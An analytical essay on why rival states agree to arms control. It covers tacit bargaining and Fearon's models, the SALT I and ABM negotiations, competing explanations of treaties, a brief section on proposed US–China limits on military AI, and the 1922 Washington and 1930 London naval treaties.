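Tacit bargaining requires no signature or ratification, but without a text the two sides may disagree about what counts as restraint. Downs and colleagues identify other problems, including deliberate deception, poor intelligence and governments' imperfect control over their own armed forces. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defense planners tend to resist canceling a weapon even when doing so would reciprocate a rival's restraint.

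The usual model of tacit bargaining is tit-for-tat, in which each side does whatever the other did in the previous round. Downs and colleagues used a simple simulation to examine how mistakes affect it. A short calculation shows that mistakes can be very damaging. If each side misreads the other's move 5 percent of the time, the first misreading comes after about ten rounds on average. The side that wrongly sees cheating retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and this continues until another mistake breaks the cycle. In the long run, each of the four combinations of restraint and arming occurs a quarter of the time. Each side's average payoff is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25, compared with 3 for unbroken restraint. A lower error rate delays the first retaliation but doesn't change the long-run average.

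It therefore makes sense to query an apparent violation before punishing it. In Gallagher's account, Schelling and Halperin favored something similar, treating compliance as a continuing negotiation about what the rules meant, whether and why someone had broken them, and how to put it right. But a patient government risks giving a real cheat more time, which brings back the problem of delay.

For historical examples, Downs and colleagues drew on races that did not end in war. They reproduce eight from Huntington's list:

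- Britain against France, 1840–1866
- France against Germany, 1874–1894
- Britain against France and Russia, 1884–1904
- Argentina against Chile, 1890–1902
- Britain against Germany, 1898–1912
- Britain against the United States, 1916–1930
- Japan against the United States, 1916–1922
- the United States against the Soviet Union, from 1946

A race can end because the rivals' politics change, even if no restraint strategy has worked. Britain's race with France and Russia ended in 1904, when Britain and France settled their colonial quarrels in the Entente Cordiale.

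The list of cases also leaves out the races that ended in war. Similar restraint may have failed in those races, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often it fails. The Anglo-German naval race is a questionable inclusion, because Britain and Germany were at war two years after it is supposed to have ended.

### How far states can cut

Even rivals that want to save money cannot always disarm very far. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms also help a state get its way in disputes short of war, so both states can save money by limiting them together. But the cuts must not go so deep that either state would rather attack than live with the agreement, a limit called the "war constraint".

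Arming to deter an attack also makes peace less attractive to the state that arms. Suppose two equal states each have an income of 100 a year. Conquest would be worth 150 a year to the winner, after war damage, and nothing to the loser. If neither buys arms, peace is worth 100 a year to each, and a state would need more than a two-thirds chance of victory to prefer war. If each spends 25 a year on arms, peace is worth only 75, and a state with an even chance of victory would find war as good as peace. The rival then needs more arms to deter an attack, and paying for them makes peace worth less to the rival too.

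Now suppose that each state could secretly build some extra arms before the other reacted, and that its chance of victory equals its share of the two states' combined arms. Ignoring the cost of the secret buildup, peace holds only within these limits:

| Possible secret buildup | Lowest safe spending by each state | Highest safe spending by each state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 17.2 |
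| 5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| 6 | None | None |

If each state could secretly add 5 units of arms, two states that each spend 12 could agree to cut to 10 but not to 8. At 8, a state that cheated would have 13 units against its rival's 8 and a 62 percent chance of winning, which makes war worth slightly more than peace. Spending more than 12.5 is also unsafe, because peace then costs too much to be worth keeping. As in Fearon's earlier model, inspections that made a secret buildup harder would allow deeper cuts. The numbers are invented, and real governments could not locate the limits so precisely, but an agreement that cuts too deeply can still be more dangerous than a modest one.

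This argument differs from the usual security dilemma, in which peaceful states arm because they are unsure of each other's intentions. In Fearon's argument, states pay for arms even without that uncertainty. Measures to reduce misunderstanding, which were part of Schelling and Halperin's program, would therefore not remove the cost, but making a surprise attack harder would remove at least part of it.

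### Timing and missed agreements

Shared interest does not reliably predict when rivals will agree. In the early 1950s, a State Department advisory committee led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended negotiating limits on the number and type of nuclear weapons, so that neither side need fear a "sudden knock-out blow" (quoted in Gallagher). The superpowers did not limit their strategic arsenals until 1972. They had good reason to fear nuclear war throughout those two decades, so fear alone cannot explain why they agreed when they did.

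Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, explains arms control through particular political crises. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere followed years of confrontation over Berlin, during which a central Soviet worry was that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, gave up on confrontation, and a test ban offered a way to make a German bomb less likely without singling out West Germany. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, and signs that India might follow then pushed Washington and Moscow toward the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. On this account, the superpowers shared an interest in preventing war, but also in protecting their dominant position by keeping other states from getting the bomb.

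The treaties also left much of the competition unrestricted. In 1985, Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued over numbers while neglecting the race in technology, including missile accuracy and speed of delivery. Cameron explains that successive American administrations kept expanding and modernizing their nuclear forces, partly to reassure allies and win over domestic skeptics. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, privately told the West German chancellor that both countries should keep expanding their forces under the test ban. Such expansion is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments signed mainly to save money.

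Rivals may fail to agree simply because they have no shared interest in a deal. Oye passes on advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner to consider this possibility, called deadlock, before asking why two states missed a chance to cooperate. The advice is sensible, but if every treaty counts as evidence of a shared interest and every failure as evidence of deadlock, no outcome could count against the stability view. Historians would need to establish what each government wanted, using other evidence such as internal papers, before knowing whether an agreement followed.

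Rivals may also want an agreement but disagree about its terms. Fearon argued in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) that caring about the future, which makes a deal easier to enforce, can make it harder to reach. Suppose mutual arming is worth 1 a year to a state, a treaty on its rival's terms is worth 2, and a treaty on its own terms is worth 4. If *d* is 0.5, the state should hold out for another year only if it sees at least a 50 percent chance that the rival will give way. If *d* is 0.9, a 6 percent chance is enough, because the state puts more weight on the later years of better terms. Two patient governments could therefore refuse each other's drafts for years, even though either draft would leave both better off than continuing to arm.

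Defenders of the stability view can reasonably reply that governments act on the interests they recognize, and that recognizing them can take time. The 1903 British railway memorandum did not consider mutual restraint. During the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, according to Oye, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual deterrence. Governments can learn the same lesson faster from a crisis like the one over Cuba.

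The standard for monitoring also changed. According to Gallagher, negotiations in the first decade of the nuclear age deadlocked partly because the United States insisted on proven, intrusive inspections before any limits. Schelling and Halperin's circle argued that a country's own means of observation would be enough for limited agreements if they could reveal a serious violation in time to respond. That lower standard made some deals possible that had not been before, although the interest in avoiding war was the same.

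This reply saves the view but weakens it, because recognition and monitoring now mostly explain when rivals agree, and political beliefs affect both. Gallagher notes that officials in the Reagan administration thought the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war and concluded that American superiority would be safer than mutual vulnerability. They also spoke of strategic stability, but used the term to mean something the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept.

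Defenders of this view can add that treaties are an incomplete record of cooperation. Rivals can show restraint without signing anything, and a weapon that two governments each decided not to build may leave little trace in the archives. Some of the deals that seem to be missing may therefore have happened, but they are hard to distinguish from cases where neither government wanted the weapon in the first place.

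## The view that arms control is a way of competing, and the view that it changes little

Two rivals can sign the same limit while each tries to get ahead of the other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* cautions that governments have often used talks to improve their own military position, so a negotiation is not always a step toward cooperation. Other skeptics think treaties merely record what governments have already decided to build.

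### Disarmament, stability and advantage

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian Maurer takes up Jervis's remark that a theory of arms control needs a theory of what causes wars. Scholars have never agreed on what causes wars, so they also disagree about what arms control is for.

| Purpose | Supposed cause of war | What a limit should do | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Arms makers, armed forces and the militarism they promote | Shrink arsenals and weaken those groups | Until deeper cuts replace it |
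| Stability | Weapons that reward attacking first | Restrict those weapons and leave safer ones alone | Permanently |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep peaceful states stronger than aggressive ones | As long as it is useful |

People with different purposes can support the same treaty. Many advocates of disarmament praised the INF Treaty as a first step toward abolishing nuclear weapons, although it covered only one class of missile and bound only two countries.

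Maurer thinks seeking advantage through arms control is a logical way to try to prevent war, though it can look like a cynical misuse. If some governments will attack whenever they expect to win, peace depends on making them expect to lose. But nearly every government considers itself peaceful, so two rivals can both seek superiority in the name of peace. Critics also doubt that a modest military lead does much to deter an attack, especially between nuclear powers.

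Maurer lists four possible reasons why the other side would still agree. A government may trick a rival that wants stability. A politically weak leader may accept poor terms because a treaty is popular at home, as some observers think Mikhail Gorbachev did. Each side may gain an advantage in a different area, or the two may disagree about how the treaty will work out in the long run.

Suppose that two states, A and B, judge a treaty only by how far ahead it leaves A. An open race would leave A ahead by 10 points, but each side would lose the equivalent of 4 points by racing. A would then accept any treaty that left it ahead by more than 6, and B would accept any that left A ahead by less than 14. Both gain from a deal in that range, as Schelling and Halperin thought, but they compete over where in the range it falls. If racing involved no loss, the range would shrink to 10 alone, and neither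 side would gain by signing.

Room for a treaty would open up again if both sides were pessimistic. If A expected to lead by only 2 after an open race, while B expected A to lead by 18, both would sign a treaty that left A ahead by 10. At least one of them would be mistaken about the race, but neither would have to trick the other.

### How the Nixon administration came to sign the ABM Treaty

Something like this seems to have happened with missile defenses. In 1967, President Johnson warned Moscow about the cost of racing to build them. He also feared that conservatives would punish him for giving them up unilaterally, so he wanted a treaty. Soviet leaders rebuffed him at first, and by the time they agreed to Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), his presidency was nearing its end. His successor, Richard Nixon, had promised voters to restore American nuclear superiority and wanted to deploy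 a defense.

Nixon's officials disagreed about whether to deploy missile defenses. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better defense than anything the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969, Laird proposed a system called Safeguard, with a dozen major sites across the country. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that any deployment would upset the nuclear balance. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, partly agreed with both sides. He told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best."

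Congress's reluctance to fund Safeguard then changed the argument. In August 1969, the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. By autumn, Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for all twelve sites soon, so they began to favor a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress had approved. Smith and Rogers wanted a similar limit because they thought the weapon was dangerous no matter who had it. In April 1970, the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet negotiators immediately accepted the idea.

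Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer. When a Senate debate that summer made it seem that Congress might fund more sites to protect missile fields, they pressed for four American sites to every Soviet one. American negotiators later fell back to two to one, while the Soviet side insisted on equality. The Defense Department then proposed that the United States place short-range interceptors, thousands in all, beside each of its missile silos while the Soviet Union kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they were sure that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers.

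The treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites, which the parties later cut to one. It was half of SALT I. The other half, a five-year Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. According to Cameron, it left the United States with just over 1,050 launchers on land and the Soviet Union with 1,618. At sea, the limits were 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union if each side dismantled older launchers.

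| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Gave up** | A nationwide missile defense, which Congress was reluctant to fund; more launchers for five years | A nationwide missile defense; more launchers for five years |
| **Kept** | Two defense sites, with research and testing; a lead in warheads; new missiles and bombers in development | Two defense sites, with research and testing; more launchers; larger missiles |

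The treaty limited both countries' defenses equally, but it included several concessions to Laird's side. A complete ban would have been easier to check, because any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard preferred a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. The treaty also permitted research on more exotic defenses, though not tests of them. The Defense Department and Kissinger's staff insisted on a clause that let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, although Smith's side and the Soviet delegates considered the clause unnecessary.

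Supporters of stability therefore got their limits immediately, while supporters of advantage got time to develop a better defense. In the 1980s, advocates of disarmament also came to support the treaty because they thought deep missile cuts were possible only if neither side had large defenses. By the late 1990s, many supporters of advantage thought the technology was ready, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw. Maurer describes the withdrawal as the natural culmination of the treaty's founding principles. This may credit the officials of 1972 with too much foresight, because by 2001 the case for defenses rested partly on the small arsenals of "rogue states" and not on the Soviet and Chinese attacks that Laird had in mind.

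American records show clearly that some officials sought an advantage, since they kept asking for unequal terms in private, but not that the treaty gave the United States one. Evidence about Soviet motives is thin, and strategists disagree about which side was ahead. *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes rapid Soviet progress on missile defense in the late 1960s, which the treaty halted. The strategist Colin Gray argues in a 1982 essay, collected posthumously in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), that the treaty served Moscow by closing off a competition in which the Soviet Union was nearly a decade behind. Both could be right if the Soviet Union was readier to deploy and the United States had the better technology. Each government would then have had good reason to fear an open race.

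### Steering a race toward one side's strengths

A limit that applies equally to both sides can still favor one of them if it restricts what the other does well. SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number or accuracy of warheads. A country with the right technology could triple its warheads without building a launcher by putting three on each missile instead of one, each aimed at a different target. It could also improve their accuracy. By a standard rule of thumb, halving a warhead's average miss distance is as effective against a hardened silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

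The Nixon administration made full use of this freedom. Cameron reports that it expected to have about 3,200 independently targeted warheads when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977, and it pressed ahead with a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Laird told Nixon privately that the United States could stay ahead because its technology "far outstrips the Soviet Union." Gray (1974), in *The Urge to Compete*, quotes assurances of "aggressive" modernization and "vigorous" research from the Senate hearings on SALT I, and judges that the agreement had so far encouraged the technology race. Maurer (2022), in *Competitive Arms Control*, argues that steering competition toward American strengths was a central purpose of the talks.

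Later treaties restricted Soviet strengths more directly. The INF Treaty did not limit missiles on ships and aircraft, and Maurer thinks geography, organization and alliances gave the United States an advantage at sea and in the air. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, required the Soviet Union to dismantle half of its heavy missiles and cut the total weight its missiles could carry by nearly half. The United States had no heavy missiles and was already below the weight limit.

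But steering a race is difficult, because the rival adapts. Maurer acknowledges that Soviet missiles, which were larger and could carry more warheads, generally offset the American improvements for a time. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, Costlow (2022) suspects that New START's cap on long-range weapons encouraged Russia to build shorter-range nuclear weapons, much as the Washington treaty had encouraged Japan to build cruisers. A government that wants to limit its rival's strengths has to guess what the rival will be good at in ten years.

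Obvious bids for advantage also tend to fail. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, all other countries would have given up the right to build nuclear weapons, while the United States kept its own for the time being and promised to disarm eventually. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Maurer thinks agreement became easier in the 1970s partly because the two sides had roughly equal numbers of weapons, so American leaders could present limits as fair.

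Maurer (2021), in *Arms Control Among Rivals*, draws on this history to advise the United States to protect decisive leads from any limit, seek equal limits where neither side can dominate, and concede weapons it does not want to compete in. If both rivals followed this advice, neither would negotiate over weapons in which it had a decisive lead, and the talks would mainly cover weapons in which they were roughly level. The stability view also expects agreement to be easiest on those weapons.

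Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) explains that American leaders preferred to compete in technology because they were good at developing it but had trouble getting Congress to pay for large numbers of weapons. Green also thinks a better arsenal was worth having even when both sides could retaliate, because it left the Soviet Union less certain that its retaliation would succeed. This preference could conflict with arms control. In a document Green cites, James Schlesinger, as defense secretary, told his British counterpart that an attraction of cruise missiles was that they "increase the problems of verification."

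Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, praise the archival work but disagree about what the competition achieved. Charles Glaser accepts that Soviet leaders may at times have had reason to worry about their future ability to retaliate, but thinks they never lost it. Fiona Cunningham finds little in the records to show how American leaders expected a superior arsenal to help in a crisis if the Soviet Union could still destroy American cities. Cameron suggests that the advantage may have been worth more as a symbol, reassuring allies who might otherwise have built their own nuclear weapons. If so, the United States may have steered the race successfully but gained little military benefit.

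### Agreements as records of decisions already taken

Skeptics attach less importance to the negotiations. Gray wrote in 1982 that SALT agreements "simply have recorded the extant strategic nuclear balance," and that such talks can ratify only what exists or what people believe is about to exist. The Interim Agreement fits this description well, since it let each side finish the launchers it had already begun. The ABM Treaty partly fits it, because the Senate had all but ruled out a nationwide American defense before Nixon signed the treaty.

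Gray later generalized the point in *House of Cards* (1992). His "arms control paradox" is that the more strongly states are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. If so, arms control is available only to states that hardly need it. Costlow applies the same reasoning to the INF Treaty. The Reagan administration's approach changed little between 1983 and 1987, but Gorbachev came to power in Moscow, and the treaty followed.

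Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, draws on cases since the 1920s to attack five American beliefs:

- that economic liberalization leads to peace
- that the arms control process improves political relations by itself
- that American weapons drive rivals' buildups and American restraint stops them
- that rivals share American assumptions
- that they will comply with what they sign

Dodge points out that Soviet strategic warheads increased dramatically after the 1972 agreements, although many Americans had expected limits on defenses to restrain missile building. Conversely, when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, it and Russia signed a treaty reducing their offensive forces. These cases count against the simple prediction that defenses always lead to more missiles, but they can't show what either side would have built without the treaties. Dodge overstates what the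 United States gave up by describing the ABM Treaty as a ban on missile defense research, which the treaty permitted.

Two of the skeptics' claims are in tension. If treaties merely record what states would do anyway, they can't do much harm. Yet Gray thinks the ABM Treaty spared the Soviet Union a competition it might have lost, and Dodge thinks rivals use treaties to block American programs. The two claims are consistent only if treaties bind some states more than others. Dodge believes they do, because the United States keeps to the letter and even the "spirit" of an agreement, while its rivals ignore inconvenient terms. The argument then depends on how often each side complied and how much it gained when it did not.

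### Did the superpowers react to each other?

Skeptics also doubt that American and Soviet weapons programs drove each other as closely as critics of the arms race claimed. If they had, restraint on one side should have produced restraint on the other. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) summarizes two classified studies that found no such close connection. The first, a RAND study that Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe completed in 1973, found that each side reacted to the other slowly and only occasionally, in ways too varied for any general model to cover. The second, a Pentagon history begun in 1974 and finished in 1981, found that neither side's forces imitated the other's, and that each side responded selectively and slowly.

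Gray offers several reasons. A major weapon took about ten years to develop, so planners often had to respond to something that did not yet exist. The Soviet economy ran on five-year plans, and Soviet military spending grew by roughly 4 percent a year for most of the Brezhnev period, whether American spending rose or fell. The Carter administration's plan for 200 MX missiles was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator who worried that a larger force would look like preparation for a first strike.

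Even so, Gray accepts that the two sides reacted to each other at the broadest and narrowest levels. A large rise in American military spending would eventually affect Soviet spending, and Soviet engineers would look for ways to defeat a particular American weapon. He objects to the idea that, between those levels, each side quickly answered the other's major programs with its own. Slow reactions are also easy to miss. If a weapon takes ten years to build, forces in 1975 partly reflect what a government feared in 1965. The Soviet buildup of the late 1960s and 1970s, which continued while American missile numbers leveled off, could have been a delayed response to earlier American superiority. Delay is a weaker explanation for why the buildup continued after the Soviet Union had caught up.

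Costlow and colleagues see a similar pattern in China, which kept a small arsenal for half a century while the superpowers built enormous ones. It began a rapid expansion only after the American stockpile had fallen by more than 80 percent from its level when the Berlin Wall came down. They attribute the expansion to causes within China, especially Xi Jinping's decisions. The timing counts against the idea that China was simply responding to American warhead numbers. But China may have been responding to missile defenses or accurate conventional weapons, as Seitz and Ji's argument would suggest, and warhead counts would not show that.

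The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which Gray co-founded and where Costlow and Dodge work, has revived Wohlstetter's and Gray's research on this subject. Its speakers complain that critics use the idea of action and reaction to oppose American weapons. The evidence weakens the case for restraint that depends on a rival's goodwill, but it may strengthen the case for reciprocal limits. If a rival won't stop building just because the United States has, a government that wants mutual restraint will need an agreement.

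### What a limit can add if it changes no plans

Defenders of arms control can accept much of this and still find agreements useful. Suppose a government expects its rival to have 2,000 missiles in ten years, but thinks 3,000 is possible. If its own weapons take ten years to build and it can't risk falling short, it must prepare for 3,000 now. A verifiable cap of 2,000 would let it prepare for 2,000, even if the rival never intended to build more. The treaty would record the rival's existing plan, as Gray says, and still save money. Gray's point about long development times strengthens this reply, because a reliable forecast is worth more when planners must look further ahead.

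The saving would be smaller if planners did not prepare for the worst, and Wohlstetter found that American forecasts of Soviet forces were often too low. The saving would disappear if the rival could cheat undetected. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, counts transparency, information exchange and verification as parts of arms control, and thinks arms control remains useful partly because it now does more than limit weapons.

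Gray's paradox also leaves out the many rivals that are neither friends nor close to war. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* replies that restraint and political relations reinforce each other, so pursuing one can improve the other. Costlow cites New START as proof that arms control doesn't improve relations, because Russia invaded Ukraine only four years after signing it. Yet in late 2023, after a second and much larger invasion, Costlow and colleagues still put each side's deployed strategic weapons at around 1,550, the treaty's limit. The limit had outlasted the friendlier relations that produced it, although Russia had suspended its participation by then. The weapons totals can't be attributed to the treaty alone, because modernization costs may also have kept them down.

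### The same suspicions about AI

Maurer suggested in 2018 that American leaders should design limits on AI to improve their country's competitive position. Supporters of cooperation also appeal to advantage. Brookings' *Jettisoning arms control endangers America's edge in great power politics* (2019) defends existing treaties partly by arguing that they have limited the strength of potential challengers. A rival that reads such arguments has some reason to distrust the next American proposal.

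Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, suspect China of using arms control to compete. They argue that Beijing favors international limits on AI because it intends to cheat, while American law would make the United States comply. They add that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. They would rather the United States deny China and its allies chips, manufacturing tools and expertise for as long as it can.

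In an October 2026 commentary in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the director of an institute at Fudan University in Shanghai expresses the opposite fear. The commentary responds to a call by Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, for the United States and China to learn from Cold War arms control. The director takes the comparison seriously and agrees that the two countries should accept reciprocal constraints. But the director warns that if Washington treats any narrowing of its lead as a threat, one-sided restrictions could be presented as arms control and write the existing gap into international rules.

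These fears concern different kinds of treaty. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of military AI capability and the laggard scores 60.

| Limit | Leader | Laggard | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze at their present level | 100 | 60 | Leader keeps its lead |
| Both accept a ceiling of 100 | 100 | Up to 100 | Laggard can catch up |
| Both sign a freeze, but only the leader obeys it | 100 | No effective limit | Laggard can overtake |

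A freeze that both sides obeyed would preserve the American lead, as the Chinese author fears. Being behind therefore gives China a reason to want a freeze only if it also expects to cheat or to keep improving in ways the freeze does not cover. Under an equal ceiling, however, China could catch up without breaking any rule. Dodge and Hochberg's second argument therefore depends on either their first argument or a limit that lets China catch up within the rules.

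Their evidence that China would cheat is mainly its record on trade agreements, along with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They give no example of China breaking an arms control treaty. China's record under the arms treaties it has joined would be more relevant, as would evidence that it continued a secret program while its diplomats offered limits. The claim that China strongly prefers AI arms control also fits poorly with the wariness about the term in the commentary, though a single newspaper article is weak evidence of government policy.

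The Chinese author's charge would be more convincing if the United States proposed a freeze at present levels, or demanded limits on Chinese systems while keeping its export controls. The commentary cites America's stated aim of consolidating its leadership in AI and an October order removing DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies' systems. Both are evidence that the United States wants to stay ahead, but neither is an arms control proposal. The commentary's suggestions, such as incident reporting, emergency channels and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions, would not limit either side's capabilities, so they leave open the question of who would gain from a cap.

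A government's attitude to inspection could be better evidence of its intentions than its speeches. A state that planned to cheat would probably welcome limits and resist inspectors. But Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that an honest state might also resist inspectors, for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, so a refusal would not prove bad faith.

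## What past agreements show about the competing explanations

Each of the four explanations can account for almost any treaty after the fact. They differ more in their predictions about when rivals should agree, on what terms, and what should happen next. The table's row for racing theory draws on models by Fearon and by Stafford and Trager.

| Explanation | When rivals should agree | What the terms should be | What should happen afterward |
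|---|---|---|---|
| Racing theory | When a race would cost a lot compared with the prize, and the gap between the rivals is moderate | Limits on weapons that are slow to build and hard to hide | Restraint lasts until one side sees a chance of a lasting lead |
| Stability and savings | When both sides would lose from a race | Limits that cut spending and make attack harder | Spending stays down, and limits spread to other weapons |
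| Advantage | When each side expects to come out ahead | Limits on the rival's strengths, after hard bargaining | Competition moves to whatever the treaty leaves free |
| Skepticism | When relations have already improved, or nobody much wants the weapons | Limits close to existing plans | Little changes, and the treaty collapses when relations worsen |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good test because it covered the most powerful weapons of its day. The same three rivals, the United States, Britain and Japan, also negotiated four more times over the next fourteen years, with very different results.

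### Three building programs

In 1921 the United States was partway through a program, begun in 1916, to build ten battleships and six battle cruisers. Battle cruisers had battleship guns but less armor and more speed, and navies called both types capital ships. Japan had responded with a plan for eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain still had the world's strongest navy and was preparing to build four new battle cruisers.

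Japan was under the most financial strain. Its naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) puts the navy's share of the national budget for fiscal 1922 at 32 percent in Japan, compared with 12 percent in the United States and 9 percent in Britain. In 1921 the Japanese economy shrank by more than 8 percent and the British economy by 9.7 percent. Japan's navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, had championed the buildup but admitted he did not know how to pay for it.

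These figures fit both racing theory and the view that rivals agree to save money. Neither explains as easily why the United States, which could best afford to race, made the proposal. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far ahead should refuse a deal. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that both Katō and Austen Chamberlain, a senior British minister, expected the Americans to outbuild their countries.

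The American lead was less secure than it looked from London and Tokyo. Congress had voted overwhelmingly for talks on naval cuts, and Fanning thinks Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes realized that the public would not support large arms spending. The British and Japanese feared how much the United States could build, while Hughes worried that Congress would not pay for it. All three governments were pessimistic about an open race, so each had something to gain from a treaty.

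President Warren Harding thought he could benefit even if the talks failed. He wanted the six battle cruisers, and a month before the conference he told a journalist that the United States would race if the others refused its terms. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who helped with the planning, expected Britain and Japan to reject the offer and take the blame. The offer was therefore partly a bid for advantage over foreign navies and Harding's critics at home.

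### The American offer and the final bargain

On November 12, 1921, Hughes surprised the other delegates by naming the ships that each country should give up. He also proposed that nobody start a new capital ship for ten years. The cuts, as Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, presented them, were:

| | New ships to abandon | Older ships to scrap | Tonnage, counting ships under way as finished |
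|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 846,000 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,000 |
| Japan | 7 under way, plus 8 planned | 10 | 449,000, without the planned ships |

The United States had already spent more than $330 million on its fifteen new ships, and some were over 80 percent complete. Skeptics have trouble explaining this part of the deal, because Congress might well have refused to start more ships but would probably not have scrapped nearly finished ones unless Britain and Japan made sacrifices too. Their case is stronger for Japan's eight planned ships, which Japan had not begun and probably could not afford, and for Britain's older battleships, some of which had already gone for scrap.

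The final limits appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924):

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage in capital ships instead of 60 percent. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, so the American side knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. It held out for 60 percent, and Japan agreed.

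In return, Katō asked for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. Without better bases in Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would have trouble fighting near Japan. Hughes agreed because he doubted that Congress would pay for those bases anyway. The freeze did not cover Hawaii, and it covered British islands only east of the 110th meridian, which left Britain free to fortify Singapore. Fanning reports that British plans to do so were worrying the Japanese by the mid-1920s.

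The haggling over ratios fits the advantage view, and Hughes's willingness to give up bases he did not expect to get fits the skeptical one. But the freeze also made it harder for either side to launch an offensive across the Pacific at the start of a war, which is the kind of limit the stability view recommends. It left the Philippines more exposed, and many US naval officers thought they could no longer defend the American colony.

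Hughes had also proposed limits on smaller warships. The United States and Britain would each have been allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan 60 percent of those amounts. France then insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines. Britain relied on cruisers and destroyers to protect its shipping from submarines, so it refused to limit them. France's demand kept the treaty from limiting the total numbers of most kinds of warship, much as a third state can upset a balance between two others in Richardson's equations.

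### The shift to cruisers

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but allowed any number of them. Cruisers had normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns, so navies could treat the new limit as a target. Japan began four large cruisers in 1923, the British naval staff recommended seventeen, and the US Navy's General Board, a group of senior officers, asked for sixteen. The advantage view predicts this kind of shift, which counts against the hope that restraint would spread from one weapon to others.

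Yet the treaty probably did not create the demand for large cruisers. American officers had favored 10,000-ton ships before the conference, and the U.S. Navy needed long-range ships because it had few bases in the Pacific. The new competition was also slower, which people at the time described as a change from "a fast gallop to a slow trot." In 1924 Congress authorized only eight of the sixteen cruisers and at first gave no money for them. Japan's finance minister cut 50 million yen from the navy's estimates for 1925 but left the cruiser program alone.

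The three powers met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers but failed to agree. The Americans wanted large ships with 8-inch guns, while the British wanted enough cruisers to guard trade routes around the world. A ceiling of 300,000 tons, for example, would allow thirty cruisers of 10,000 tons or forty of 7,500 tons, so an equal tonnage limit could suit one navy much better than the other.

Three years later, they reached agreement in London. President Herbert Hoover overrode his naval advisers and accepted fewer large cruisers and more small ones. Japan got, in effect, 70 percent of American strength in smaller warships. The powers also promised not to lay down replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

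Two political changes occurred between 1927 and 1930, while geography and ship design stayed nearly the same. Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, both took office in 1929 and were keener on a deal than their predecessors. Congress had also reacted to the failure in Geneva by passing the largest naval construction bill in a decade, which raised the likely cost of not agreeing. Because the two changes came close together, the comparison cannot show which mattered more. It does suggest that a shared interest in saving money was not enough to produce an agreement.

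### How the naval treaties ended

An economic slump helped bring governments to the Washington naval conference in 1921, but after 1930 the deeper slump of the Great Depression made naval limits less popular in Britain, where politicians came to value shipyards as a source of jobs. If rivals agree mainly to save money, the Depression should have made limits more popular. How expensive an arms race seems to a government evidently depends on what else it wants from the spending.

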